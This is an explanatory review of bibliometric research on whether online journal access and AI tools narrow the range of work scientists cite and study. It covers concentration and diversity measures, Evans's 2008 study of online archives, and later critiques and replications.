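# Do digital search and AI tools narrow science? The bibliometric evidence

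## How narrowing in science is defined and measured

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, their authors and the citations between them. Since journals began to move online in the 1990s, bibliometric researchers have asked whether digital tools change what scientists read and build on. They began with searchable journal archives and have more recently added machine learning and language models. The worry is collective narrowing, a fall in the range of work that a whole field reads, cites or studies. This can happen even if each scientist's own range stays the same or grows.

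Each scientist in a group can read more papers while the group as a whole reads fewer different ones. Suppose three chemists find papers by browsing the journals in their own libraries. Each reads two papers a month, with no overlap, so together they read six. They then start using one search engine that lists the most cited papers first, and all three read the same four papers a month. Each chemist now reads twice as many papers, but the group reads four different papers instead of six. Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* describes the general form of this effect in online shops. Software that recommends products can lead each customer to new things and still reduce the overall variety that customers buy, because it often steers similar people to the same products.

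Citation records don't show everything scientists read. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) reported that scientists cited fewer journals and articles as more issues came online. Open Access News (2008) suggested that researchers might be viewing more articles and citing fewer of them. Wilson Quarterly's *virtually invisible* describes a Cornell University study in which people read free articles far more often than articles behind a subscription, but free access brought the articles no extra citations. A study based on reference lists can therefore show that a field cites a narrower range of work, but not that its researchers read less widely.

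### Fewer works, unequal citations, fewer topics

Three different changes go by the name of narrowing, and a field can undergo one of them without the others.

One form of narrowing is a fall in the number of works that are cited at least once. If a field publishes 100 papers in a year and later authors cite 80 of them, a drop from 80 to 40 is narrowing in this sense, even if the citations are spread evenly across those 40.

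Narrowing can also mean a rise in citation concentration, which is how unequally citations are distributed among papers. For example, researchers might keep citing the same 80 papers but start giving most of their citations to five of them.

Narrowing can also mean that scientists study fewer topics, which has no fixed connection to who cites whom. If most immunologists turned to a single virus and cited one another's papers fairly evenly, their field would cover fewer topics while its citations became more equal. Concentrated citations are therefore weak evidence of a loss of topics, and vice versa.

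Whichever sense of narrowing a study adopts, it may compare two groups of papers at one time or follow a whole field over the years, and one result does not imply the other. Suppose the conventional papers in a field cover topics 1 to 10 and the papers that use AI cover topics 11 to 13. The AI papers are the narrower group, but they have widened the field from ten topics to thirteen. A field can also narrow without any difference between the groups. If funders move their money to one disease, for example, scientists with and without AI may drop other subjects at the same pace.

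To establish a trend, a researcher has to apply the same measure to the whole field in successive years. Finding that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than other papers isn't enough, because the effect on the field depends on how many AI papers there are and what work they replace. The field narrows if scientists abandon seven old topics to write AI papers on three popular ones, but its range hardly changes if the AI papers are a small addition to work that continues as before.

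### Citation databases

Nearly all of the studies use one of two databases. One is Web of Science, a commercial product owned by Clarivate, which combines separate citation indexes for the sciences, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities. It includes only selected journals, and this selection affects the results. In *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) note that it covers the references of natural and medical scientists best and those of the social sciences and humanities much less well. It has also added journals over time, so a change in its totals may come from the index rather than from science. To guard against this, Kozlowski and colleagues limited their main analysis to journals that Web of Science had indexed throughout 1980 to 2020.

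OpenAlex is an open database that covers much more than Web of Science, but its records are less consistent. Its founding paper, *OpenAlex* (2022), reports about 209 million works, including articles, books, datasets and theses, with about 50,000 added each day. The records come from sources such as Crossref (a registry of digital identifiers for publications), PubMed and university repositories, and for older works from the Microsoft Academic Graph. A later review, *OpenAlex* (2025), counts 271.3 million works as of November 2025, plus 192 million records with poorer metadata that users can choose to include.

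### Measures of citation concentration

The most common measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all papers have the same number of citations, to 1, when one paper has every citation. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the papers from least to most cited and plots the share of all citations that the bottom 10 percent, 20 percent and so on have received. This plot, called a Lorenz curve, is a straight diagonal line if all papers are cited equally. The Gini coefficient is the area between that diagonal and the actual curve, divided by the area under the diagonal.

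The Gini coefficient also equals the average absolute difference in citations over all ordered pairs of papers, including each paper paired with itself, divided by twice the mean number of citations. For four papers with 0, 0, 2 and 8 citations, the average difference is 3.25 and the mean is 2.5, so the Gini coefficient is 3.25 / 5 = 0.65.

Gini coefficients for citations are normally high. *Inequality in Societies, Academic Institutions and Science Journals* (2014) puts the coefficient for income or wealth at 0.30 to 0.65 in most countries, and for citations to a year's papers at about 0.70 across universities and 0.65 across journals. It can be higher still within an individual scientist's output. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) finds an average of 0.81 for a set of world-leading scientists, including Richard Feynman, whose top 10 percent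 of articles hold 71 percent of their citations. A high coefficient is therefore not evidence of narrowing unless it has changed or differs between comparable groups.

Very different citation patterns can also produce nearly the same Gini coefficient. If half of 100 papers receive no citations and the other half share them equally, the coefficient is 0.5. If one paper receives half of all citations and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is 0.49. The coefficient alone therefore can't distinguish a field where many papers are neglected from one where a single paper dominates.

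The top 1 percent of papers hold 2 percent of the citations in the first field and 50 percent in the second, so a top-percent share distinguishes the two. This measure ignores how citations are distributed among the remaining papers, which is why Kozlowski and colleagues rely on the Gini coefficient and use the shares of the top 1, 5 and 10 percent as a check. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, calculate the percentage of papers needed to account for 20, 50 or 80 percent of citations. They also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which US antitrust authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Applied to citations, the index is the sum of the squares of each paper's share. It depends heavily on the number of papers. If 100 papers share the citations equally, the index is 0.01, and if 200 papers do so,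 it is 0.005, even though citations are spread equally in both cases.

The simplest measure is the share of papers that no one has cited within a fixed period after publication. Excluding self-citations, Kozlowski and colleagues find that the share of Web of Science papers with no citations after ten years fell from 34 percent for papers published in 1980 to 11 percent for those published in 2010.

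That fall complicates every other measure, because uncited papers count as zeros in the Gini coefficient. In the example of four papers with 0, 0, 2 and 8 citations, dropping the two uncited papers lowers the coefficient from 0.65 to 0.30, though no references have changed. *The Memory of Science* (2016) concludes that the disappearance of uncited papers, caused by a growing supply of references, is enough to explain why citation inequality has decreased.

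Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, show why such a decrease need not mean that scientists choose their references differently. If a field publishes 1,000 articles and later authors make only 500 citations to them, at most half of the articles can be cited. With 1,000 citations, all of them can be. To isolate the effect of growth, the team simulated a field with fixed citation preferences. They sorted imaginary articles into a top 1 percent, a next 9 percent, a next 20 percent and a bottom 70 percent. An article in each rank was four times as likely to attract a given citation as one in the rank below, so a top article was 64 times as likely to attract it as a bottom one. When they let the numbers of articles and citations grow as they had in the real data, the Gini coefficient fell year after year.

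Results also depend on whether a study counts citations forward or backward. A forward count takes all the papers of one year and counts the citations they later receive. A backward count takes the reference lists of one year and looks at the papers in them, so it leaves out uncited papers unless the researcher adds them. Kozlowski and colleagues counted in both directions for 1980 to 2020, with and without uncited papers. With uncited papers included, the Gini coefficient fell by 5 to 8 percent in both directions. Without them, it rose by 4 to 7 percent in the backward count and fell slightly or did not change in the forward count. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute the difference to growth, which keeps moving papers from the uncited group to the bottom of the cited group, where they stretch the distribution. They argue that uncited papers belong in the calculation because they are part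 of the scholarly record. That is a reasonable choice of what to measure, but it exposes the result to the growth effect that Kim and colleagues describe, so a lower coefficient may only mean that there are more references in total.

### Measures of topic spread

Researchers now usually compare the subject matter of papers using embeddings, because citations do not show it directly. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model produces from a text such as a paper's title and abstract. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together. The topic diversity of a collection of papers (how much they differ in subject) is then measured by how far their points spread out.

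Studies of science often measure that spread in one of two ways. Average pair distance is the mean distance across all pairs of papers. The second measure is the distance from the centre of the papers, found by averaging their coordinates, to the farthest paper. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, apply this second measure to 41 million natural-science papers and call it "knowledge extent".

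These measures can disagree about which of two collections is broader. For example, one collection might have four papers at −2, −2, 2 and 2 on a line, and another might have four at −1, −1, −1 and 3. In the first, two of the six pairs are 0 apart and four are 4 apart, so the average pair distance is 16 / 6 = 2.67. In the second, three pairs are 0 apart and three are 4 apart, so the average is 12 / 6 = 2. Both collections are centred at 0, but the farthest paper is 2 from the centre in the first and 3 in the second. The first collection is therefore broader by average pair distance, while the second is broader by greatest distance from the centre.

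The two measures disagree here because they respond in opposite ways to a change in balance. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026), drawing on earlier work on diversity, separates variety (how many categories a collection contains), balance (how evenly its items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Both collections on the line contain two topics that lie 4 apart, so they have equal variety and disparity and differ only in balance. The first has two papers on each topic, and the second has three on one and one on the other. As papers crowd onto one topic, the average pair distance falls. The centre also moves towards the crowd and away from the lone paper, so the greatest distance from the centre rises. By that second measure, crowding, which most people would regard as a form of narrowing, appears in this case as a gain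 in breadth.

Greatest distance also depends on one paper, so a single stray or misclassified article can set the value for the whole collection. Large samples are more likely to contain such an article, so the samples in a comparison need to be the same size. Average pair distance has a different fault. A field whose papers all sat in four extreme corners, with nothing between them, would score as more diverse than one that covered the whole area. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows this with 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Stacking four points in each corner gives an average pair distance of 0.91, the highest value possible, while spreading the points across the square gives only 0.71.

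Su and colleagues tested 21 such measures. They built sets of 10,000 items in which only variety, only balance or only disparity increased from one set to the next, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure responded to only one of these properties. Average pair distance did well on simulated points, but on sentences from Wikipedia its agreement with the correct order fell to about half, and they advise against using it. It also ranked the balance and variety sets poorly with one embedding model and reasonably well with another. The ranking of measures may not carry over exactly to scientific abstracts, which are longer than the single sentences tested. Still, the results give good reason to distrust a finding about topic range that rests on one measure and one embedding model.

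### Difference and cause

Even a well-measured difference between scientists who use AI and those who don't may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who takes up AI rather than from what AI does. If well-funded laboratories take up AI first, scientists who use AI will publish more than others, but they might have done so without it. Similarly, scientists who already work on subjects with plenty of data have more use for AI, so AI papers may cluster on those subjects even if AI hasn't moved anyone there.

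In a natural experiment, an outside change gives some researchers a tool or data and not others, for reasons unrelated to their work. For example, a publisher might put the back issues of some journals online first because their pages were easier to scan. Since the scanning order is unrelated to the quality of the articles, a later difference in citations is more likely to come from online access. The design depends on that lack of connection, so if the publisher had started with its most popular journals, the difference could again reflect a selection effect.

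An event study compares outcomes before and after a dated change with outcomes in a group that did not undergo it. The comparison group accounts for changes that affected everyone, such as longer reference lists. Researchers normally check that the two groups followed parallel trends before the date, because if they were already diverging, the later gap may continue that earlier trend.

Collective narrowing is hard to detect with either design because it is a property of a field, not of its individual members. Suppose a search tool reaches half the chemists in a field and they begin to cite the same few papers. Those papers become famous, and the other chemists begin to cite them too. A comparison of the two halves would then show little difference, even though the tool had narrowed the whole field. To detect the effect, a study needs the outside change to reach some fields, topics or journals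 and not others.

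## The 2008 study of online journals and citations

Journals moved online at different times and posted different amounts of their back issues. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, used these differences to test whether online access narrows the range of work scientists cite. His paper appeared in *Science* in July 2008 and, in Polish translation, as *Publikacje elektroniczne a zawężenie obszaru poszukiwań nauki i wiedzy* (Evans, 2008). According to *Research Publications Online* (2008), a press release from the US National Science Foundation, which funded the work, he took up the question after a student asked him how the internet had shaped science. He found that earlier research dealt mostly with how much faster and more widely scholars could search, not with how searching affected their work.

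The answer wasn't obvious in advance. As Evans points out, search might have widened the range of cited work by leading researchers away from the core journals of their fields and towards scattered articles that suited their own problems better.

### Data and design

Evans used the directory *Fulltext Sources Online* to find how much of each journal was available online in each year. Information Today began publishing the directory twice a year in 1998. It lists journals held in commercial databases such as EBSCO and Ovid, and journals that are free on a publisher's or journal's website, with the years of back issues available for each.

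The citations came from Thomson Scientific's indexes for the sciences, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities, which covered about 6,000 of the most cited journals from 1945 onwards. Evans matched the indexes to the directory by ISSN, a standard identifying number for journals. This gave him 26.0 million articles from journals that had come online by 2004 and 8.1 million other articles that cited them, which together make up the 34 million in his abstract. The indexes also label nearly every journal with one to three of 300 subject codes, such as "ornithology", which Evans treated as subfields. He ran his analyses for citations to each journal and again for citations to each subfield.

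Evans's main variable was the depth of a journal's online archive, meaning the number of years of issues available online. He measured it in the year before the citing paper came out, when its authors were presumably gathering their references. For papers published in 2004, a journal that had put its issues from 1995 to 2003 online by 2003 would have a depth of nine years. He measured paid and free archives separately to estimate an effect for each.

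He then used a fixed-effects model, which compares each journal only with itself over time. Suppose later authors cite 900 articles a year from journal A, which is online, and 100 from journal B, which is not. The gap may exist because A is more prominent rather than because it is online, so the model leaves it out and estimates how A's citations change as its own online archive gets deeper.

Evans also controlled for the calendar year, because citation habits were changing across all of science. He controlled for the average length of the citing articles and the number of references in them, because longer papers with more references tend to cite older work.

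Papers might also have cited recent work only because they were about recent discoveries. To allow for this, Evans calculated how old the words in article titles were, giving more weight to distinctive words. The weight of a word was (1 + ln *tf*) × ln(*N*/*df*), where *tf* is the number of times it appears in the title, *df* is the number of that year's articles that contain it, and *N* is the total number of articles that year. In a year with a million articles, a word that appears once in a title and in 100 articles gets a weight of 9.2. A word in half of all articles gets 0.7, and a word in every article gets zero. A title about microRNAs therefore counted as new, even if its other words were old.

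This design removes any fixed difference between journals, but it isn't a natural experiment, because publishers decided when to put each journal online. If a publisher digitised a journal just as researchers were losing interest in it, the estimated effect of online access would include that loss. Controlling for the calendar year would not correct this, since it removes only the trend that journals share. The period of online access was also short. The citations run from 1965 to 2005, but the directory starts in 1998, and the average archive in the data was only 1.85 years deep.

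### Age, number and concentration of cited works

The average cited work was 5.6 years old, counting only works from the 20 years before the citation. Each extra year of a journal's back issues online was associated with a drop of 0.088 years, or about a month, in the average age of the articles cited from it. Evans estimated that if a journal put 15 years of back issues online, both in paid databases and free of charge, the average age would fall to a little under 4.5 years. The pattern was the same for subfields, though the estimates were less precise. The result is surprising because one might expect old articles to be easier to cite once they are online.

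The largest effects were on the number of different articles cited. In an average year, researchers cited 632 articles from a typical journal, again counting only the previous 20 years. Evans estimated that five more years of both paid and free access would reduce this from about 600 to 200. Within a subfield, the number of cited articles would fall by about 40 percent, from 25,000 to 15,000, but the number of cited journals would fall by only 16 percent, from 19 to 16.

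One extra year of free access was associated with a 14 percent fall in the number of different articles cited. Research Information's *Online journals reduce citation count* gives this figure for any additional year of back issues, but Evans reports it for free access. A 14 percent fall compounded over five years would take a journal from 600 cited articles to about 280, so the drop to 200 also depends on extending paid access.

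The estimates for numbers of articles rest on a weaker comparison than the estimates for age. Evans used a negative binomial model, which suits widely varying counts. In his version, the journal-specific term sets how widely each journal's counts vary, not their average level. The model may therefore not fully remove lasting differences between journals, whereas the fixed-effects model for age does.

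All of these falls are relative to a rising trend. The number of different articles cited grew every year from 1965 to 2005, as scientists published more and the indexes expanded. If a journal would have gone from 600 cited articles to 700 in print only, but reached 650 after going online, Evans's method would record a loss of 50. Gingras, Larivière and Archambault (2009) objected in *Literature Citations in the Internet Era* that, across the whole literature, citations were reaching further back and becoming less concentrated. Evans replied that he accepted the trend, and that he had tested whether citations to journals with deeper online archives were narrower than they would otherwise have been.

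Evans counted how many different articles all authors cited between them, holding the number of references constant. He did not measure whether scholars cited fewer papers in their own work, although the press release and news reports often described the finding that way. Reference lists could stay just as long while overlapping more, which is narrowing in the collective sense.

Evans used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to test whether researchers also spread their citations less evenly among the articles they did cite. The average index for a journal was 0.088, and he estimated that ten more years of paid access would raise it to 0.105, an increase of almost 20 percent. A journal would have an index of 0.088 if about 11 articles shared its citations equally, and 0.105 if between nine and ten did. The index also rises when researchers cite fewer articles, so some of this increase may reflect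 the drop in cited articles that he had already measured.

Free access slightly reduced the concentration of citations among a journal's articles, slightly increased it among a subfield's articles, and increased it considerably among a subfield's journals. Paid access increased concentration in all three cases. Evans took the overall similarity between free and paid access to mean that online access changes citation in the same way whoever provides it. Bill Hooker, whose analysis Open Access News quotes, concluded from the same figures that paid access was the main cause of the increase.

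Evans also tested whether online access spread citations to recent work more widely while concentrating citations to older work on a few classics, but his estimates did not fit that pattern. He repeated the analysis for periods ranging from the latest year alone to the previous 30 years. Each extra year online was associated with a 9 percent fall in the number of articles cited from the latest year, and a 7 percent fall in the number cited from the previous 20 or 30 years. The results for concentration were less consistent, but the largest increase, 1.5 percent per extra year online, was also for articles from the latest year.

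The effect varied by field, though published accounts give only the direction of the differences. According to the press release, life scientists showed the strongest tendency to cite fewer articles, while the change was weaker in business and law. Scholars in the social sciences and humanities were the most likely to shift to newer work. Research Information also lists medicine, mathematics and the humanities among the fields that cited fewer articles, and reports that researchers in business, law and other social sciences cited a wider range. Evans replied to Gingras and colleagues that the narrowing held for nearly all broad subfields, and that many alternative versions of the analysis gave larger effects than those he had published.

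### Browsing, searching and following links

Evans attributed these results to a change in how researchers find articles. In a printed journal, the main index is a table of contents listing titles and authors. Readers looking for one article have to turn pages and glance at others, including older work and work on neighbouring subjects, and they end up citing some of them.

Online, readers can search many journals at once and sort the results by relevance or date, so they no longer come across older and less closely related articles while looking for the ones they want. This part of the argument would explain why researchers cited fewer and newer works.

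Hyperlinks could also influence citations by showing readers which earlier papers other researchers thought important. Readers may take those choices as a sign of quality and cite the same papers, which makes those papers easier for the next reader to find. Evans compared this with research on other markets, where the most popular products win a disproportionate share of attention as the market grows, copies become cheaper and buyers see more of one another's choices. He argued that moving articles online strengthens all three conditions.

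Evans expected consensus to form faster as a result. If researchers quickly find the prevailing opinion, they are more likely to adopt it and to cite the papers behind it. Findings that don't win support early may then be forgotten. In the press release, he compared these findings to films that cinemas drop when nobody goes to see them on the first weekend.

Evans knew which journals were online and which articles later authors cited, but he had no record of what anyone searched for, clicked on or read. A listing in the directory doesn't show that a particular author used the online copy instead of the printed one, or even that the author had online access, since their library might not have subscribed to the database.

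Evans relied on earlier surveys of researchers and studies of library use for evidence of a shift from browsing to searching. Those studies support the claim that more people were searching online, but they don't connect any search to a citation. The evidence on reading was also disputed. Carol Tenopir, an information scientist whose surveys Evans cites, told the Chronicle of Higher Education that researchers were reading more older articles and using more journals than before, as Open Access News reported.

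The claim about consensus has the least support, because Evans had no measure of whether scientists agreed. Christopher von Bartheld and two colleagues made this point in a letter printed alongside the one by Gingras and colleagues. Authors cite papers to confirm them, to refute them, or to give background and technical details, and citation indexes don't record which. Scientists who cite the same papers might disagree about them. Evans acknowledged that he had counted references without knowing their purpose. He added that reference lists omit many ideas that authors mention without formally citing.

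His data also left out some places where citations might be more varied. The indexes didn't include references in articles' online supplements, though he thought these were unlikely to change the result. They also left out blogs, wikis and other new forms of scientific publishing, which he expected to link to the latest research, but possibly to a wider range of it.

### Gains and costs of faster consensus

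Evans accepted that online search is more efficient and helps researchers find current opinion quickly, but he worried about what they might lose. He argued that poor indexing had been one of the main benefits of print libraries, because it made researchers look at unrelated and older articles and so helped them connect different parts of science. He gave Newton's *Principia* and Darwin's *Origin of Species* as examples of what wider reading could produce, describing each as the product of more than a decade in which its author engaged with scholars from earlier centuries and with the debates of the day. Evans saw the modern research article as a step away from such works, and online searching as another. These examples illustrate his view but are not evidence for it, since his data begin in 1945.

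Other researchers questioned whether the change was a loss. K. Brad Wray, then a visiting scholar at Cornell University, wrote in the same set of letters that few papers influence later work anyway, and that scientists might be spending less time on irrelevant reading. Von Bartheld and his colleagues suggested that reference lists might have become shorter because authors knew the literature better and could choose more relevant papers. Evans replied that there was no evidence that online access gave researchers more proof or better judgement. The question remains open because his study measured the range of cited work, not the quality of the research that cited it.

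Hanne Andersen, a philosopher of science at the University of Aarhus, argued that whether a narrow focus helps science depends on the state of the field. She drew on Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, in which researchers work out the details of an accepted theory, and revolutions, in which they replace it. In her view, a narrow focus makes normal science more efficient but holds back progress when results begin to contradict the theory and scientists need alternatives.

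Evans agreed that online searching probably favours developing recent ideas over creating new ones, but he doubted that it helps normal science. Working out a theory can take generations and depends on details scattered across many papers. He cited an estimate that journals had published more than a billion molecular interactions in 25 years, far more than individual researchers could find and use. If online search makes scientists forget older papers sooner, it could slow this work too.

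Evans hoped for software that would extract claims from papers, compare them and draw conclusions from the combined claims. He thought this could support both normal and revolutionary science. He didn't propose a return to print, and he thought scientists would not go back to physical libraries anyway. He later co-wrote a 2026 study of scientists who use AI.

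## Later tests of whether online access concentrated citations

Evans asked how citations to a journal changed as more of its issues went online. Most of the researchers who disputed his answer instead measured how concentrated citations were across whole fields from year to year. Only a few returned to his question and compared journals or articles that differed in how readers could access them.

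### A century of citation counts

In a reply to Evans, Larivière and colleagues counted the citations that about 27 million Web of Science papers, dating back to 1900, received within two and five years. They excluded citations by each paper's first author. Only 10 to 20 percent of papers from the early 1900s received a citation, compared with about half by the early 1970s. Among papers published in 2005, 80 percent in medicine, 60 percent in the natural sciences and engineering, and 55 percent in the social sciences received a citation within two years.

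Citations also spread over more papers. In medicine, the share of papers that received 80 percent of the citations rose from 24 percent for papers from 1990 to 33 percent for papers from 2005. It rose from 23 to 28 percent in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19 to 28 percent in the social sciences. The humanities showed no trend. About 7 percent of humanities papers received 80 percent of the citations in 2005, perhaps because scholars there often cite books instead of articles.

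In medicine and the natural sciences, citations became more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990, then began to disperse. Publishers didn't start putting full-text articles online until the mid-1990s, so online access can't have started the dispersal, although it may have helped it continue.

The team also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the measure of concentration that Evans had used. It fell over the century in every field except the humanities. When the team calculated it from reference lists, as Evans had, 2007 was the least concentrated year on record. The index rose during the two world wars, when scientists published fewer papers and so had fewer to choose from. Because the index is sensitive to the number of papers, there is reason to be cautious about its long decline.

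Larivière and colleagues acknowledged that they had no data on which journals were online. They argued that Evans's effect must be marginal or an artefact, since most journals had gone online by then and citations were dispersing anyway. That doesn't follow if something else was spreading citations faster than online access was concentrating them, which is roughly what Evans replied.

### Longer reference lists

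Reference lists have grown, and this alone makes citations look less concentrated. In *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, McCabe and Snyder (2015) sampled articles from 100 economics and business journals. They found that the average article had 56 percent more references in 2005 than in 1985, because it was 38 percent longer and had 18 percent more references per page. This growth in references accounts for almost all of the 61 percent rise in citations to those journals over the same period.

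To see the effect on measures of concentration, imagine a field with ten equally good papers, where later authors choose what to cite at random. Each citation has a 9 in 10 chance of missing any particular paper. If authors make ten citations, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.35, so on average about 35 percent of the papers remain uncited. If authors make thirty citations, the chance falls to 0.04, and only about 4 percent remain uncited. The Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fall as well:

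| Average result for ten equally attractive papers | 10 citations | 30 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers with no citations | 35% | 4% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.19 | 0.13 |

In this example, authors have no preferences in either case. The apparent inequality comes from chance, which matters less as citations accumulate. In a real field, some papers do attract more citations than others, but chance has the same effect on top of that difference.

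Kim and colleagues, whose simulations showed the same effect at the scale of real fields, also developed a correction for it. They counted the citations received within two years by about 6.4 million English-language articles published from 1996 to 2014 in health, the social sciences, the humanities, and mathematics and computer science. For each year after 1996, they drew a random sample of as many articles as the field had published in 1996, then a random sample of as many citations as the 1996 articles had received. They calculated each measure on these samples, repeated the process and averaged the results. In simulated fields with fixed citation preferences, the correction removed the false decline.

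Most of the decline also disappeared in the real data. The corrected Gini coefficient did not change in the humanities and fell only slightly in the social sciences and in mathematics and computer science. It fell more clearly in health, but only until about 2005. The share of papers with at least one citation barely rose outside health. The corrected Herfindahl-Hirschman index was flat in the other three fields but rose in health after 2007, so citations in health became more concentrated at the top while a smaller share of papers went uncited.

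Kim and colleagues concluded that science had neither narrowed, as Evans claimed, nor broadened, as Larivière and colleagues claimed. They pointed out that a flat trend can also result from two opposing changes. For example, pressure to publish might fill journals with papers that few people cite, while better search tools help researchers find and cite more of the literature.

Their correction could hide an effect of online access. If search tools make relevant work easier to find, authors may cite more of it, and the correction would remove that increase along with the rest of the growth in reference lists. The correction is the right method for testing whether authors spread a given number of references more or less evenly, which is close to what Evans asked. The uncorrected share of cited papers is more informative about how much of the literature anyone uses at all. Their data also start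 in 1996, after publishers had begun to put journals online, so they can't be compared with the period before online access.

### Uncited papers and the conflict between measures

Kozlowski and colleagues attributed the disagreement between Evans and his critics to uncited papers, which do not appear in reference lists. The Gini coefficient they calculated from reference lists rose when they excluded uncited papers but fell when they included them.

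This explains why two researchers using the Gini coefficient might disagree, but it can't fully explain why Evans and Larivière reached opposite conclusions, since both used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which ignores uncited papers. The remaining difference is that Larivière and colleagues followed totals for whole fields, which include the effects of growth, while Evans estimated departures from the general trend.

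Kozlowski and colleagues also found that concentration fell mainly from 1990 until sometime between 2005 and 2010, and was flat or rising before and after, depending on the method. In two-year citation counts, the share held by the top 10 percent of papers fell from 50 to 44 percent, and that of the top 5 percent fell from 34 to 30 percent. The top 1 percent kept about 10 percent of citations throughout, so the papers that lost share were those just below the most cited.

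Part of the dispersal came from Europe and Asia publishing more in the indexed journals, not from how people search. The team removed all papers and references from one region of the world at a time and recalculated how many of the remaining papers had no citations. Removing North America made the largest difference at the start of the period, but the effect of removing Europe or Asia grew during the 1990s. Authors in these two regions supplied many of the single citations that keep a paper from going uncited, so fewer papers went uncited as they published more.

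### Older articles and less prominent journals

The team that runs Google Scholar, Google's academic search engine, published two studies in 2014 that seem to contradict Evans directly. *On the Shoulders of Giants* found that, in articles published from 1990 to 2013, the fraction of citations to work at least 10 years old grew substantially, as did the fractions for work at least 15 and 20 years old. Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues (2015), in *Reviving the past*, got very similar results with a different data source and different measures.

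*Rise of the Rest* (2014) reports a similar change for journals. For each of 261 subject categories, the Google team took the 1,000 most cited articles of each year and counted how many appeared outside the category's ten most cited journals. This number rose steadily from 1995 to 2013 in all nine broad areas of research. By 2013, journals outside the top ten received at least half of all citations in six of them.

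The fixed number of ten journals weakens this result. In a field with 50 equally cited journals, any ten receive 20 percent of the citations. If the field grows to 100 such journals, any ten receive only 10 percent, so the elite would appear to lose influence even if readers' habits stayed the same. *Are elite journals declining?* (2013), by Larivière and two colleagues, also dates the start of the change too early for online access to have caused it. The share of the most cited papers published in traditionally elite journals has fallen since the late 1980s or early 1990s.

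The Google team suggested that researchers cite older work and less prominent journals more often because search has made them almost as easy to find as recent articles in leading journals. This is a guess that reflects well on Google's own product, and the team didn't test it by comparing researchers who used search engines with those who didn't.

*Back to the past* (2016) offers a less flattering explanation for the same trend, as a hypothesis rather than a result. Google Scholar tends to put the most cited documents at the top of its results, and many users don't look beyond the first page. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so the ranking would lead readers towards them. If so, search engines make reference lists older, contrary to Evans's finding, but they do it by concentrating attention on already well-known papers, as he feared.

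Kim and colleagues noticed a small increase in concentration among the most cited papers in mathematics and computer science since about 2008. They speculated that computer scientists' early use of digital search tools and their strict conference deadlines might have contributed. They left the effect of search engines and recommendation software on what scientists cite to future research.

### Economics and business journals, volume by volume

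McCabe and Snyder came closest to repeating Evans's comparison. They recorded citations made from 1980 to 2005 to nearly 260,000 articles, published between 1956 and 2005 in 63 economics and 37 business journals. They asked publishers when each journal went online and checked the dates against library catalogues and archived copies of websites. They said the directory Evans had used for these dates omitted the earliest years of online access, gave some wrong dates and left out JSTOR, a large digital archive of back issues.

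They then estimated how online access affected citations to a volume, meaning all the articles a journal published in one year. With no control for quality, being online appeared to raise a volume's citations by nearly 300 percent in the median estimate. When they compared each volume only with itself before and after it went online, the median effect fell to 5 percent. Citations to a volume usually peak in its fifth year and then decline. When they also controlled for this ageing, the median effect fell to 1 percent, and none of the estimates differed significantly from zero.

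The dates on which volumes went online strengthen this comparison. JSTOR put the 1956 to 1989 volumes of the *American Economic Review* online in a single batch in 1996, when the 1956 volume was 40 years old and the 1957 volume was 39. The 1956 volume was 39 in 1995, before it went online, so its citations that year show roughly how many the 1957 volume could have expected in 1996 without JSTOR. Other journals joined in different years, which separates the effect of JSTOR from events that affected the whole field. The main worry about Evans's design was that publishers might have chosen dates according to whether citations to a particular volume were rising or falling, which is unlikely when a publisher works in large batches.

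Although the average effect was zero, McCabe and Snyder found that doubling the number of institutions that subscribed to JSTOR raised citations to the volumes in it by about 10 percent. They found no increase for back issues on ScienceDirect, the publisher Elsevier's website. JSTOR had started five years earlier and covered many leading journals back to their first issues, which may be why researchers used it more.

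JSTOR's effect was generally strongest for old articles. When JSTOR was the only online source, doubling subscriptions raised citations by 17 percent for articles from 1956 to 1965, 10 percent for those from 1966 to 1975, and 4 percent for those from 1986 to 1995. Evans's result on age would suggest the opposite. The pattern fits the simpler expectation that online access matters most for articles readers would otherwise have to fetch from a library's storage building.

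In the first of two tests of concentration, McCabe and Snyder divided each volume's articles into fifths by the citations they received in the first two years with data, then estimated JSTOR's later effect on each fifth separately. Because the ranking uses only earlier citations, an article isn't classed as popular based on the citations being explained. Articles in the most cited fifth gained, but so did less cited ones. The estimates for the least cited fifth were too imprecise to be conclusive.

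They therefore also measured the share of a volume's articles that anyone cited in a given year, which was 21 percent on average. For articles from 1956 to 1965, doubling JSTOR subscriptions raised this share by about 18 percent of its previous level. The gain shrank for later articles and vanished for those from 1996 to 2005. JSTOR thus led researchers to cite more different articles in these journals, whereas Evans had estimated that they would cite fewer as archives went online.

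McCabe and Snyder blame the difference on Evans's controls. He compared each journal with itself but did not do the same for volumes, and he assumed that all journals followed the same trend over time. When McCabe and Snyder applied a similar trend to their own data, online access appeared to raise citations by up to 61 percent, but the effect vanished under their fuller controls. This shows that his method can generate a false effect. They didn't repeat his analysis, though, because they estimated total citations and he estimated how many different articles were cited.

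Evans found a weaker effect in business than in the life sciences, so McCabe and Snyder tested his claim where he would have expected to find less of it. They ran similar analyses for 100 history journals and 100 biology journals. They report that JSTOR's effect on total citations was about the same in these journals, but they don't report how it affected concentration. Their study period also ends in 2005, a year after Google Scholar appeared.

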